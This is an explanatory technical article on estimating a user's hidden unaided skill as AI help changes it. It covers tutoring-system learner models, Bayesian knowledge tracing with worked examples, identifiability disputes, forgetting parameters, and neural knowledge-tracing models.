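# Representing a User's Skill as a Hidden State That AI Help Changes

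## What it means to treat a user's skill as a hidden, changing state

A learner model is a computer system's estimate of what a person knows or can do, which the system updates each time the person attempts something. Tutoring programs have used learner models for decades, and one proposal is to give them to general-purpose AI assistants, which people use to write, program and plan. The assistant would also need a model of how each kind of help raises or lowers the user's skill. It could then weigh the benefit of helping with today's task against the effect on the user's unaided skill, meaning how well she would do that kind of task without the assistant. Unaided skill differs from assisted performance, which is the quality of what the user and the assistant produce together.

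A programmer brings her AI assistant the same kind of bug every week, a date that comes out one day off because two parts of a program assume different time zones. The assistant can rewrite the faulty lines, hint at where to look, explain how the error arises, or let her try first. After ten weeks, the log shows ten bugs and ten fixes, but it doesn't show whether she could fix the eleventh alone. The log is equally consistent with her having been able to fix all ten quickly but being too busy, never having understood the problem, or having understood it in week one and since forgotten.

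### Performance and learning

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI assistants existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines "learning" as relatively permanent changes that support later retention and transfer to new situations, and "performance" as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. The paper reviews experiments in which one changed without the other. In a classic experiment from 1930, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats through a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found none until day 11. Up to then, the third group made as many errors as the group that never got food. Once the food appeared, its errors fell at once to about the level of the group that had always found food, which showed that the rats had been learning the maze while their behaviour gave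 no sign of it.

Scores during practice can also overstate learning. Practising one thing repeatedly in a block usually raises scores during the session, but spreading the practice out usually gives better retention later. Soderstrom and Bjork also review evidence that people mistake their own good performance during practice for learning, so asking the programmer how much she has learned would not be a reliable measure either.

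An assistant can widen the gap, because part of the performance is no longer the person's. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve ordering puzzles in three phases. In the middle phase only, some of them could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal the correct position of one object. The researchers then used the middle phase to predict each person's final, unaided score. On average, the predictions were too high by 0.22 correct placements per minute for people who had used the AI and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. These errors are modest relative to the groups' average final scores of 3.42 and 3.86. Participants also chose whether to ask for help, so the result does not prove that the help did any harm, but it does show that using the same measure for aided and unaided work overrated the people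 who had help.

### The learner model in tutoring systems

Intelligent tutoring systems are programs that teach a subject and adapt to the individual student. In *Student Modelling*, VanLehn (1987) found that many of them infer a model of the student's current understanding and fit the instruction to it, although he found no accepted definition of what it means to teach intelligently. He compared this inference to a doctor diagnosing a hidden disease from its symptoms. The system can use the model to decide whether a student is ready for the next topic, when to offer unsolicited advice, how hard the next problem should be, or which concepts an explanation can assume the student knows.

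*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, a later account by VanLehn, describes tutoring programs as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a task. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes, giving hints and feedback and, in many systems, updating the learner model. That model usually consists of many knowledge components, which are pieces of skill or knowledge, such as adding fractions, that the system tracks separately. VanLehn's algebra example shows why these components stay hidden. A student who has reached 2.3x = 42.45 types x = 18.46. The computer records one step, but the student may have set up the division, worked out the decimals and rounded the result, and none of these three mental events appears on the screen.

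The tutor closest to the programmer's case taught the programming language Lisp. *Individual Differences and Predictive Validity in Student Modeling* (Corbett, Anderson and colleagues, 1994) describes how the tutor broke programming into several hundred if-then rules and displayed a "skill meter", with one bar per rule for the probability that the student had learned it. The tutor's makers wanted to predict how students would do without it, so they tested the predictions with similar exercises in almost the same editor, with the help switched off. This is an unaided check, and every learner model meant to measure unaided skill needs one.

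### The four parts of the proposal

The proposal keeps the tutor's basic design but changes what the model has to account for. Its hidden state is the user's unaided skill, which nobody can observe directly and the system must infer from noisy evidence. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), a mathematical study of repeated AI use, represents this skill as a number between 0 and 1 that determines a person's expected performance when working alone. Any single result may be above or below that level because the task was odd or the person was tired. One number is too crude for the programmer, who may be good with time zones but poor with memory leaks, so a practical version needs one for each knowledge component. Because the system can't observe these skills directly, it stores probabilities over their possible levels.

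The observation model takes a supposed level of skill, the task, and the help the person received, and gives the probability of each thing she might do, such as succeeding, failing or asking a particular question. The system then works backwards from what she did to revise its estimate of her skill.

The model needs help as an input because success is weaker evidence of skill when the programmer had help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant initially estimates a 40% chance that she has the skill to fix the time-zone bug. People with the skill succeed 95% of the time, with or without a hint. People without it succeed 10% of the time alone and 60% of the time with a hint. If she fixes the bug, the estimate should rise to about 86% if she worked alone, but only to about 51% if she had a hint. If the assistant writes the fix, the estimate should stay at 40%, because the bug disappears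 whatever she knows. The scaffolding effect of help is the boost it gives to the current attempt only. A model that omits this effect will overestimate her skill when she succeeds with help.

The transition model predicts the skill a user will probably bring to the next task from her current skill, what she and the assistant each did, and perhaps the time that has passed. Knowledge tracing, the standard method of estimating mastery from a record of attempts, already includes a similar model. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes Bayesian knowledge tracing, the oldest form of the method, as having a fixed chance of learning at each attempt and, in the usual version, no forgetting. The kind of help does not affect the transition in that model. The proposal makes help an input, so the predicted skill next week can differ depending on whether the same person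 received a hint or a finished answer.

It is not obvious how a transition model should represent help. Wu and colleagues fitted a model in which each person's change in ability depended on their starting ability and on how they had worked in the middle phase. People who spent a larger share of their time reasoning before they asked for help tended to gain more. The number of requests added no further information. The 95% interval for the first association barely excludes zero (estimate 0.125, interval 0.002 to 0.246), and the association is not causal evidence. Still, it suggests that a transition model should track who did the thinking, although that is harder to log than the number of requests.

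The last part is the decision rule, which uses the current estimate, the forecast for each kind of help, and the importance of the present task to choose whether to fix, hint, explain, or let the programmer try. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, built a working example for control shared by a person and a machine, as in a partly automated car. Their planner scores possible paths by a weighted sum of task reward and "learnability", which they estimate from the gap between how the learner would do from a given position with assistance and without it. They therefore don't need an explicit model of how assistance changes learning, but they still have to choose the weights, which they set equal in a simulated test. Data on the programmer's skill can't determine how much a deadline today matters relative to her competence next year, so she, her employer or the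 assistant's developer has to decide that.

### Why an assistant is a harder case than a tutor

A tutoring system teaches a curriculum that its designers know in advance. The part of the Lisp course that Corbett and colleagues tested had 54 rules and at least 64 exercises, and each exercise was linked to the rules it required. An AI assistant, by contrast, has to handle whatever requests users bring. Before it can estimate a user's skill, it has to work out which skills the request involves and whether, for example, a bug the user had last month was the same kind as the current one.

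An assistant also has less evidence of a user's skill than a tutor does. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) describes the original Lisp tutor, which checked a student's code almost symbol by symbol and stepped in at the first mistake, so it always had an attempt to judge and a standard to judge it by. Knowledge tracing assumes scored answers like these. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that conversation breaks that assumption, because the evidence of what a student knows is buried in free-form language. That paper is about tutoring, where the student at least tries to answer. The programmer may just paste in an error message and ask for a fix. Her message contains no attempt of her own, and it doesn't show any practice she gets away from the assistant.

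The right kind of help also depends on what the user wants. A student uses a tutor to learn, and accepts withheld answers and regular tests. A programmer with a time-zone bug just before a release wants it fixed, and may have good reason never to think about time zones again. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) contrasts a mentor, who puts the other person's growth ahead of immediate results, with current AI systems, which developers optimise for instant and complete answers. The contrast is fair, but an assistant should not always act like a mentor. Insisting on teaching the programmer would be as bad a mistake as letting a trainee learn nothing.

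### Teaching effect, missed practice and erosion

Apart from its scaffolding effect, help can affect skill in three lasting ways. A teaching effect is a lasting gain in unaided skill caused by the help. For example, the assistant explains to a user how servers store times, and a month later she fixes a similar bug by herself. Missed practice is learning that does not happen because the assistant did the work. The user can do as much as before, but less than if she had worked on the bug herself. Erosion is the loss of skill the user already had.

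The case for taking missed practice seriously goes back to the theory behind the Lisp tutor. Anderson and colleagues distinguish facts, which a student can learn by being told, from the rules for using them, which they call "skills that are only acquired by doing". If they are right, even an excellent explanation replaces only part of what the attempt would have taught. It can add to the user's knowledge of time zones while depriving the user of practice at tracking down a fault.

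Missed practice and erosion are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. Erosion has occurred when the same person does worse on a later unaided check than on an earlier one. Missed practice can leave her scores level or even rising, so detecting it requires a comparison with similar people who did the work themselves. In the puzzle experiment, unaided scores rose by 1.95 correct placements per minute among people with no AI, by 1.66 where AI help cost more, and by 1.32 where it cost less. The evidence for a difference between the no-AI group and the group whose help cost less is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). If the difference is real, it is missed practice, since average scores rose in every group.

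Researchers do not always distinguish the erosion of existing skill from missed practice. Srivastava and colleagues present their method as a remedy for "skill atrophy", which suggests erosion, but the 60 people in their driving-simulator studies were learning to park and to race. The main result is that they gained up to seven times as much unaided skill with the method as under standard shared control. This is evidence about missed practice, and it does not show whether the method would protect an experienced driver's skill. Huang and Vishnoi put both losses into one equation. As a person delegates a larger share of her tasks to the AI, the term for learning from practice shrinks and a second term reduces her existing skill. Their main model has no teaching effect, and only a variant includes learning from the AI.

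### Where the proposal stands

All four parts exist in some working form, but researchers have mostly tested them separately. Adak and colleagues found few complete examples even among tutors built on language models, where one would expect to find the parts together. Of the 88 studies they coded, 20 kept an explicit estimate of the learner's state and 14 used it to choose what the tutor did next. Only 9 combined both with an explicit teaching policy and a measured outcome for the learner or the task.

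Tutoring platforms have instruments for tracking users' skill, but Fan (2026) found no equivalent for general-purpose assistants in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review that also proposes a measurement framework. Two of the large datasets in the review did record both how people worked and how well they later did, but they came from an adaptive-learning platform and competitive programming, where tests or ratings are part of the service.

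## Bayesian knowledge tracing: estimating a skill from right and wrong answers

Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed Bayesian knowledge tracing for their programming tutors, including the Lisp tutor, and it reached its standard form in the mid-1990s. It is still the most widely used model of student learning, according to *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* by Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro. It is about the simplest working model with a hidden skill, an observation model and a transition model, so most of the difficulties in estimating an AI user's skill already arise in it.

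The model has one yes-or-no variable for each knowledge component, representing whether the student has mastered it. An estimate of 0.7 therefore means a 70% chance that she has the skill, whereas in Huang and Vishnoi's model it would mean a level of performance.

### The four parameters and the update

Corbett and Anderson (1992), in *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor*, describe each component with four parameters:

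- Initial mastery (L₀) is the probability that the student has the skill before her first attempt, for instance from reading about it.
- Learn (T) is the probability that a student without the skill acquires it at an opportunity to use it.
- Guess (G) is the probability that she succeeds without the skill.
- Slip (S) is the probability that she fails despite having it.

The guess and slip parameters form the observation model, and they cover more than luck and carelessness. Beck and Chang point out in *Identifiability* (2007) that a "guess" can also be a student answering correctly from partial knowledge, or a speech recogniser scoring a wrong answer as right.

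Each attempt changes the estimate in two steps. Let L be the probability of mastery before the attempt. The first step applies Bayes' rule to the answer:

After a correct answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After an error: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The top line of each fraction is the probability that she has the skill and gives this answer. The bottom line is the probability of this answer whether or not she has the skill. The second step allows for the chance that she learned from the attempt:

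New L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The new L is the starting point for the next attempt. The probability of a correct answer on that attempt is L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G.

Suppose the programmer with the time-zone bugs works without her assistant. Let initial mastery be 0.30, learn 0.10, guess 0.20 and slip 0.10, all invented numbers. Her chance of fixing the first bug is then 0.41, the sum of 0.27 for having the skill and succeeding (0.30 × 0.90) and 0.14 for succeeding without it (0.70 × 0.20). If she fixes the bug, the probability that she has the skill is 0.27 divided by 0.41, or about 0.66. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, bringing the estimate to about 0.69. A second correct fix raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98.

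If she fails on the third bug instead, the estimate drops from 0.92 to 0.63. The drop is large because, with these parameters, someone without the skill is eight times as likely to fail as someone with it (0.80 against 0.10). A success is weaker evidence, because someone with the skill is only four and a half times as likely to succeed as someone without it (0.90 against 0.20).

The calculation leaves out everything else about the attempt, including how hard the bug was and how long ago the user worked on it.

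### What a tutor does at 0.95

Tutors usually treat a skill as mastered once its estimate reaches 0.95. In Corbett and Anderson's tutor, each section of the course introduced a few programming rules. Students completed a fixed set of exercises, and then the tutor chose remedial exercises until every rule in the section reached the threshold. The programmer would be finished after her third correct fix. If she failed on the third bug, she would need two more successes, raising her estimate to 0.90 and then 0.98.

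Corbett and Anderson tested this procedure with 25 students. On top of the 40 required exercises, the students needed an average of 23 remedial ones, with individual totals ranging from 1 to 49. Students who needed more exercises tended to do worse on the final quiz (the correlation was −0.44). If the threshold had meant the same thing for everyone, they would have done as well as those who needed fewer.

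One likely reason is that the tutor used the same four parameter values for every student. When Corbett and Anderson fitted the parameters separately for students with high and low quiz scores, average initial mastery was 0.63 for the high scorers and 0.49 for the low scorers, and the average learn rate was 0.53 and 0.48. Shared values overestimate weaker students' mastery, so those students stop practising too early.

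Corbett and Anderson also considered explanations that fault the model less. The quiz used a different coding environment, and some students may have prepared better for it. A more troubling possibility for the model is that some students learned rules that worked for the exercises but differed from the rules in the tutor's model. For example, a student with an everyday idea of what a list is can handle simple lists in Lisp, and so appear to have mastered the skill, but then get stuck when lists contain other lists.

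### Fitting the parameters

The model needs values for its four parameters, but counting answers in a log isn't enough to estimate them, because the log does not record when each student mastered the skill. If it did, the slip rate, for example, could be calculated as the share of errors among attempts by students who had the skill.

The usual method, expectation-maximisation, starts from guessed parameter values and uses them to compute, for every attempt in the log, the probability that the student had the skill at that moment. It then counts as before, but with these probabilities as fractional counts, so an attempt with an 80% chance of mastery contributes 0.8 of an attempt to the slip calculation. The counts give new parameter values, and the cycle repeats until the values settle. As Shchepakin and colleagues explain, the fit improves from round to round, but the procedure can stop at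 a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. Different starting values can therefore lead to different parameters.

Expectation-maximisation returns a single value for each parameter without showing how uncertain it is, whereas full Bayesian fitting returns a range. The researcher first gives each parameter a prior distribution, which describes the values considered plausible. The software then combines the priors with the data and draws thousands of parameter sets in proportion to how credible they are. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026) present a software package that does this in *StanBKT*. They tested it on the ten most-practised skills in data from ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, using about 794,000 answers for fitting and 189,000 for testing. Expectation-maximisation took 3.35 seconds and full Bayesian sampling took 822 seconds, and both predicted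 69.4% of the test answers correctly.

The extra computation is worthwhile when researchers want to study the parameters themselves. Pradhan and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 688 sixth-graders solved 29 order-of-operations problems, with spacing and colours that agreed with the correct order, conflicted with it, or were neutral. Conflicting colours lowered the guess rate by 0.082 compared with neutral ones (95% interval 0.040 to 0.121). Every interval for the effect on the learn rate included zero. The cues seem to have changed how students answered during the exercise, but there was little sign that they changed how fast students learned. Researchers studying an AI assistant would also want to separate these two effects and report intervals, because a point estimate alone could make a chance difference in the learn rate look like a teaching effect.

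### Adjusting the model to the person

The standard model has separate parameters for each skill but not for each student. Wang (2015), in *Student Modeling within a Computer Tutor for Mathematics*, added four parameters for each student, so that a student could learn fast or slip often across all skills. Wang tested this version on 100 eighth-graders, 50 skills and 53,450 problem records. The root mean squared error of its predictions was 0.420, compared with 0.433 for the standard model, a small but reliable gain (always predicting 50% would score 0.5). In simulations with few students or few skills, the individualised version did worse than the standard model, probably because it had too many parameters for the data.

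*Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* notes that adding an overall ability level for each student improves prediction, but that most models that do this have no principled way to handle a student they were not fitted on. Some assume that a new student is average. An assistant would have this problem with every new user, and again with every new kind of task.

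The hierarchical version in StanBKT allows each group or person to have different parameters but pulls them towards the shared values, most strongly where there is little data. Some other extensions give each problem its own guess and slip rates, so that a hard bug can count for more than an easy one. Others add the tutor's help as an input.

Ignoring differences between people can also be unfair. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) showed that knowledge tracing can serve some populations of students worse than others, and that wrong assumptions about how students learn can have the same effect. A cruder rule, which declares mastery after a set number of correct answers in a row, also had both problems.

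### The identifiability dispute

Beck and Chang raised a more basic objection in 2007. They argued that many different parameter sets give identical predictions of students' answers but different estimates of what the students know, so even large amounts of performance data cannot determine the parameters. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

Beck and Chang's example uses three parameter sets, all with a learn rate of 0.10 and a slip rate of 0.05. Initial mastery is 0.56, 0.36 and 0.01, and the corresponding guess rates are 0, 0.30 and 0.53. For a class of students, all three sets predict the same average success rate at every attempt, rising from about 53% towards 95%. But over half the class starts with the skill under the first set, and almost nobody does under the third. By their count, students need 24 practice opportunities to reach the mastery threshold under the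 first set and 32 under the third.

van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, explained where the coincidence comes from. If the first attempt is number 0, the average success rate at attempt j is

1 − S − (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀)(1 − T)ʲ

The guess rate G and initial mastery L₀ enter this formula only through the product (1 − S − G)(1 − L₀), so a higher guess rate can exactly offset a lower initial mastery and leave the average curve unchanged.

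The cancellation fails for individual students, because the guess rate affects the update differently after a success and after an error. Applying the update equations to Beck and Chang's three sets shows how far apart they are by the second attempt:

| Initial mastery | Guess | Chance of success, first attempt | Second attempt, after a success | Second attempt, after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
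| 0.56 | 0.00 | 53% | 95% | 15% |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 53% | 74% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 53% | 58% | 57% |

One correct answer proves mastery if students can't guess correctly, but the first answer provides almost no evidence about mastery if guesses are right more than half the time. Researchers can distinguish these cases using a log of each student's answers in order, but not a chart of class averages.

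Bayesian knowledge tracing is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces visible signs. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) used an existing theorem about such models to show that the model's parameters are identifiable under mild conditions. In *Identifiability of Hidden Markov Models for Learning Trajectories in Cognitive Diagnosis*, Liu, Culpepper and Chen (2023) considered the classical identifiability conditions for hidden Markov models too strong for practical analysis and proposed weaker ones.

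Doroudi and Brunskill are right about the mathematics, but the theorem does not resolve Beck and Chang's practical complaint. Identifiability guarantees a unique answer with unlimited data, but real data are limited and noisy. Beck and Chang's data came from 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who read about 1.95 million words aloud to a computer tutor with an unreliable speech recogniser. They treated each of 3,532 distinct words as a separate skill. Standard fitting gave about a quarter of the words a learn rate of 0.002 or less. The fitted model implied that a child would need 22,313 practice opportunities to master the word "twist".

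Beck and Chang addressed this by adding prior distributions that favour plausible values. The figure for "twist" fell to 15. As one would expect, initial mastery also became more closely related to how common a word is in English, which now explained 16% of its variation, up from 1%. Predictions of the children's answers hardly changed, going from 0.614 to 0.620 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

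The developer of an AI assistant could show that a learner model predicts users' next successes about as well as any rival model and still have a badly wrong estimate of their skill. Priors help, but when data are scarce, the estimate will mostly reflect the developer's assumptions.

### Degenerate parameters

Doroudi and Brunskill argued that researchers had confused identifiability with a different problem, which does occur in practice. The parameters that fit the data best can have values that contradict what the parameters are supposed to mean. The clearest case is a model in which knowing a skill makes success less likely. This happens whenever guess and slip add up to more than 1. In an invented example, the guess rate is 0.70 and the slip rate is 0.60, so people without the skill succeed 70% of the time and people with it only 40%. With a learn rate of 0.10, a correct answer lowers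 an estimate of 0.50 to 0.43, and an error raises it to 0.70.

Such results are possible because the basic mathematics doesn't require the state labeled "mastered" to have the higher success rate. Fitting the model only identifies two states with different success rates and a one-way passage from the first to the second. Van de Sande notes that if students do well at first and badly later, the best fit to their average results is a declining curve, and the "mastered" state becomes the one with more errors.

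The simplest protection is to forbid these values. StanBKT caps guess and slip at 0.5 each. Shchepakin and colleagues derived a looser condition, that guess and slip together must not exceed 1. They also derived a second condition, that initial mastery must lie above a floor of (1 − G)T / (1 − S − G). A run of errors can push the estimate down only to this floor, because every attempt carries some chance of learning. With the programmer's original parameters, the floor is about 0.11. If her initial mastery were 0.05, failing to fix the first bug would raise her estimate to about 0.11, which makes no sense because a failure is evidence against mastery.

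These limits keep the parameter values plausible but don't make the model correct. Doroudi and Brunskill showed that degenerate parameters can appear when the data come from a learning process other than the one the model assumes. Such values may be a useful sign that the model's assumptions are wrong, and a developer who simply caps the parameters will miss it.

### No forgetting, and the forget parameter

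Because the standard model has no forgetting, it cannot represent erosion at all.

The estimate falls from 0.92 to 0.63 after the programmer's error because she may never have had the skill and may have fixed the first two bugs by luck. The fall doesn't mean that she lost a skill she once had. Once she has a long record of success, luck becomes a very unlikely explanation for it, and the only remaining explanation for repeated errors is that she has the skill and keeps slipping.

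Suppose she fixes ten time-zone bugs in a row by herself, leaves such bugs to her assistant for a year, and then fails to fix the next six without it. With the same invented parameters, the estimate after the sixth failure is still 0.97, above the mastery threshold. The year doesn't affect the estimate because the standard model updates it only when she attempts a bug herself, and she attempted none that year.

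A common extension adds a fifth parameter, forget (F), the probability that a student who has the skill loses it between one attempt and the next. Pradhan and colleagues give the new second step, which replaces the learning step:

New L = L′(1 − F) + (1 − L′)T

The first term is the chance that she had the skill and kept it, and the second is the chance that she lacked it and learned it. Setting F to zero gives the standard model. With an invented forget rate of 0.05 and the other values as before, the estimate for the programmer is about 0.94 after ten successes. Her first failure lowers it to 0.65, the second to 0.26 and the third to 0.14. Unlike the standard model, the extended model allows for the possibility that she had the skill and lost it.

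Because she may lose the skill before the next attempt, the estimate for that attempt always stays below 1 − F, which here is 0.95. A tutor with the usual mastery threshold of 0.95 would therefore keep setting her exercises indefinitely.

Forgetting is also hard to tell from slipping. A student who slips should soon succeed again, while one who has forgotten the skill should keep failing until she relearns it, so telling them apart takes several more attempts. Pradhan and colleagues simulated 100 students with a true forget rate of 0.01 and a true slip rate of 0.05, then fitted the model to 80% of the resulting answers. Their estimates were 0.022 for forgetting and 0.036 for slipping. Both are off by about two standard deviations, in the directions we would expect if the fit had mistaken some slips for forgetting. A single simulated data set can't show that this happens regularly, but this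 one had up to 30 scored attempts per student on one skill, far more than an assistant is likely to see.

Even with the fifth parameter, the chance of losing the skill is the same at every step, regardless of how much time has passed or whether the programmer spent that time fixing bugs or delegating them. A model of how AI use erodes skill would have to include both factors.

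## Neural networks and language models as learner models

Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill as something a person either has or lacks, and models it separately from other skills. Neither assumption fits the programmer very well, since she may be partly competent with time zones, and her record with memory leaks is probably evidence of how well she debugs in general. Other learner models relax these assumptions, but they differ greatly in how much data they need and how transparent they are.

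### Skill as a point on a scale

Item response theory, the standard framework behind modern educational tests, puts people and tasks on one scale. In its simplest form,

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability. A person whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. In an invented example, a programmer with an ability of 0.5 has a 73% chance of fixing a bug of difficulty −0.5 and a 27% chance with one of difficulty 1.5.

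A common extension multiplies the difference by the task's discrimination, which is how well the task separates stronger from weaker students (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026, *Foundational ASSIST*). If both bugs have a discrimination of 2, her chances become 88% and 12%. Tasks with high discrimination make good unaided checks because a single result is strong evidence about ability.

Basic item response theory gives each person one fixed ability, so a system that tracks a learner over time has to keep re-estimating that ability. *Back to the Basics* (2016) re-estimated it after every question and found that this method estimated proficiency better than neural networks did.

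Performance factors analysis uses counts of past results instead of an ability. For a single skill, the probability of success is

σ(easiness + a × past successes + b × past failures)

With an easiness of −0.5 and weights of a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 (again invented), the programmer has a 38% chance of fixing her first time-zone bug and a 60% chance of fixing the next one after two fixes and one failure. The weights are hard to interpret because a past success raises the forecast partly because practice teaches and partly because people who succeed tend to be better to begin with. Counts also ignore order, so someone who failed three times and then succeeded three times gets the same forecast as someone who did the reverse, although the second person may be losing the skill.

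### Deep knowledge tracing

Piech, Bassen and colleagues (2015) replaced these hand-built formulas with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. They called both the method and the paper *Deep Knowledge Tracing*.

Suppose a developer distinguishes 50 kinds of bug. Each attempt becomes a list of 100 slots, with one slot for succeeding at each kind and one for failing at it. If time-zone bugs are kind 7, a fix puts a 1 in slot 7, a failure puts a 1 in slot 57, and every other slot holds 0. The network then combines this list, xₜ, with its memory of all earlier attempts, hₜ₋₁:

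hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The new memory hₜ is a vector, in Piech and colleagues' experiments a list of 200 numbers. A last step converts it into forecasts:

yₜ = σ(Vhₜ + c)

The output yₜ has 50 entries, each the probability that the programmer would succeed at one kind of bug if she tried it next. Every attempt can therefore change all 50 probabilities.

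To train the network, the developer compares one entry of yₜ, the forecast for the bug she tried next, with the result. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to that result. With a forecast of 0.8 that she would fix the bug, the penalty is 0.22 if she fixed it and 1.61 if she failed. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty over everyone in the log. Piech and colleagues got their main results with long short-term memory, a more elaborate unit that holds a value until a learned "gate" clears it.

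*How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) reports that a deep knowledge tracing network has roughly 250,000 parameters for 50 skills, compared with 200 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. The extra flexibility lets the network pick up patterns that the standard Bayesian model can't represent, such as similarity between skills, the order in which a student met them, and the student's overall ability. In one mathematics dataset, students' accuracy on earlier skills correlated at 0.39 with their accuracy on the next one.

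Many later models use attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, in place of a running memory. To predict an answer, they compare the new question with each past attempt, give the most similar attempts the most weight, and compute the probability of a correct answer from the weighted average.

### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers usually compare these models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Piech and colleagues reported 0.86 on data from ASSISTments, where the best earlier result was 0.69 and standard Bayesian knowledge tracing scored 0.67. On 1.4 million exercises from Khan Academy, another online learning platform, the network scored 0.85 and the Bayesian model 0.68.

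Khajah and colleagues found that most of the ASSISTments gap had little to do with deep learning. About a third of it seems to have come from a scoring procedure that disadvantaged the Bayesian model, since their own run of that model scored 0.73. Adding a forget parameter raised the score to 0.83 and closed another half of the gap. A version with forgetting, individual ability and automatic grouping of exercises into skills scored 0.03 below the network on ASSISTments and 0.01 below it on an engineering course, but 0.01 above it on Spanish exercises and 0.05 above it on simulated students.

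Khajah and colleagues added the forget parameter to make the model more sensitive to recent answers. Its success doesn't mean that the students were losing skills, because, as they note, a period of distraction would also make neighbouring answers similar. A developer who treats the fitted value as a rate of skill loss may be measuring lapses of attention.

Gervet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) made a broader comparison, across nine datasets, in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?* Deep knowledge tracing was the most accurate method on five of them. On the other four, the most accurate was a logistic regression that combined the ability and difficulty terms of item response theory with counts of past successes and failures. The gaps between the two methods ranged from 0.007 to 0.056, and the largest shrank to 0.016 when the researchers kept only first attempts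 at each question. An attention-based model did worse than deep knowledge tracing on all nine datasets, possibly because they were too small for it.

Which method won depended largely on the data:

- On the largest dataset, the network overtook logistic regression only with more than about a million answers to learn from.
- With a new student in that dataset, the network came close to its best accuracy after 10 answers, while logistic regression needed 60.
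- Among students with very long records, the network stopped improving after about 1,000 answers each, while logistic regression kept improving.

An assistant would benefit from the quick start, because it sees few scored attempts from most users. But it would first need the million answers, from tasks that it can match across users. A developer would probably also have to decide which bugs count as the same kind. Piech and colleagues presented deep knowledge tracing as a method that doesn't need experts to label the skills, but Gervet and colleagues got better results on most datasets by feeding it skill labels instead of question numbers (0.771 against 0.718 on one of them).

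Saputra (2026), in *When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History*, an audit from November, questioned whether such contests compare like with like. A recurrent network usually receives the full sequence of answers, whereas performance factors analysis receives only counts for the skill in question. Saputra gave three models the same information, namely the skill being tested and either the last answer or the last 20. One was a logistic model using counts. Another was the same model with a few facts about order, such as whether the latest answer on the skill was correct and how long ago it came. The last was a small recurrent network. The test covered 20,592 answers from 582 students, scored by the average squared error of the forecasts, for which lower is better:

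| Model | Last answer only | Last 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, counts | 0.1779 | 0.1767 |
| Logistic, counts and order | 0.1779 | 0.1739 |
| Recurrent network | 0.1800 | 0.1751 |

With 20 answers, the network does better than the count model and slightly worse than the one that includes order. The gap between the network and the order model is only 0.00125, and its 95% interval (0.00008 to 0.00243) barely excludes zero. Saputra tested one small network, trained once, so the result is weak evidence about neural networks in general. It does show that a network's lead over a simple model can come from a difference in the information they received.

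The audit also found that a widely used copy of the 2009 ASSISTments data differs from the corrected official release. The two versions have different sequences of answers for 817 of the 4,148 students who appear in both.

### What a learned vector leaves out

Deep knowledge tracing is trained only to predict the next answer, so no number in its hidden vector has to correspond to unaided skill. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) notes that deep knowledge tracing typically has no explicit representation of what a student knows. In the original version, the predicted chance of a correct answer sometimes fell after the student answered correctly, a fault that a later version corrected. *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (Vie and Kashima, 2023) interprets the vector as a set of changing abilities, which the last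 step of the network compares with the question. Even under this interpretation, researchers still have to work out what each ability is and check it against an independent test.

Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019), in *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, estimated a student's mastery of a skill by averaging the network's forecasts for all the problems the student had answered on that skill. Their data came from 598 sixth-graders who practised decimals without hints and then took a separate test. For putting decimals in order, the averages correlated with test scores at 0.71, whereas the final mastery estimates from Bayesian knowledge tracing correlated at 0.44. Averaging also raised the correlation for performance factors analysis from 0.28 to 0.69, so the gain came mostly from the averaging. An average over a whole course is a poor measure of a changing skill, however, because it counts the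 first attempts as much as the last.

An assistant's log would be a worse training set than this one, because the user and the assistant produced most of its successes together. Suppose 98% of the bugs in the log end up fixed. A network that always forecasts a 98% chance of a fix will be right about nearly every bug, but it will contain no information about anyone's unaided skill.

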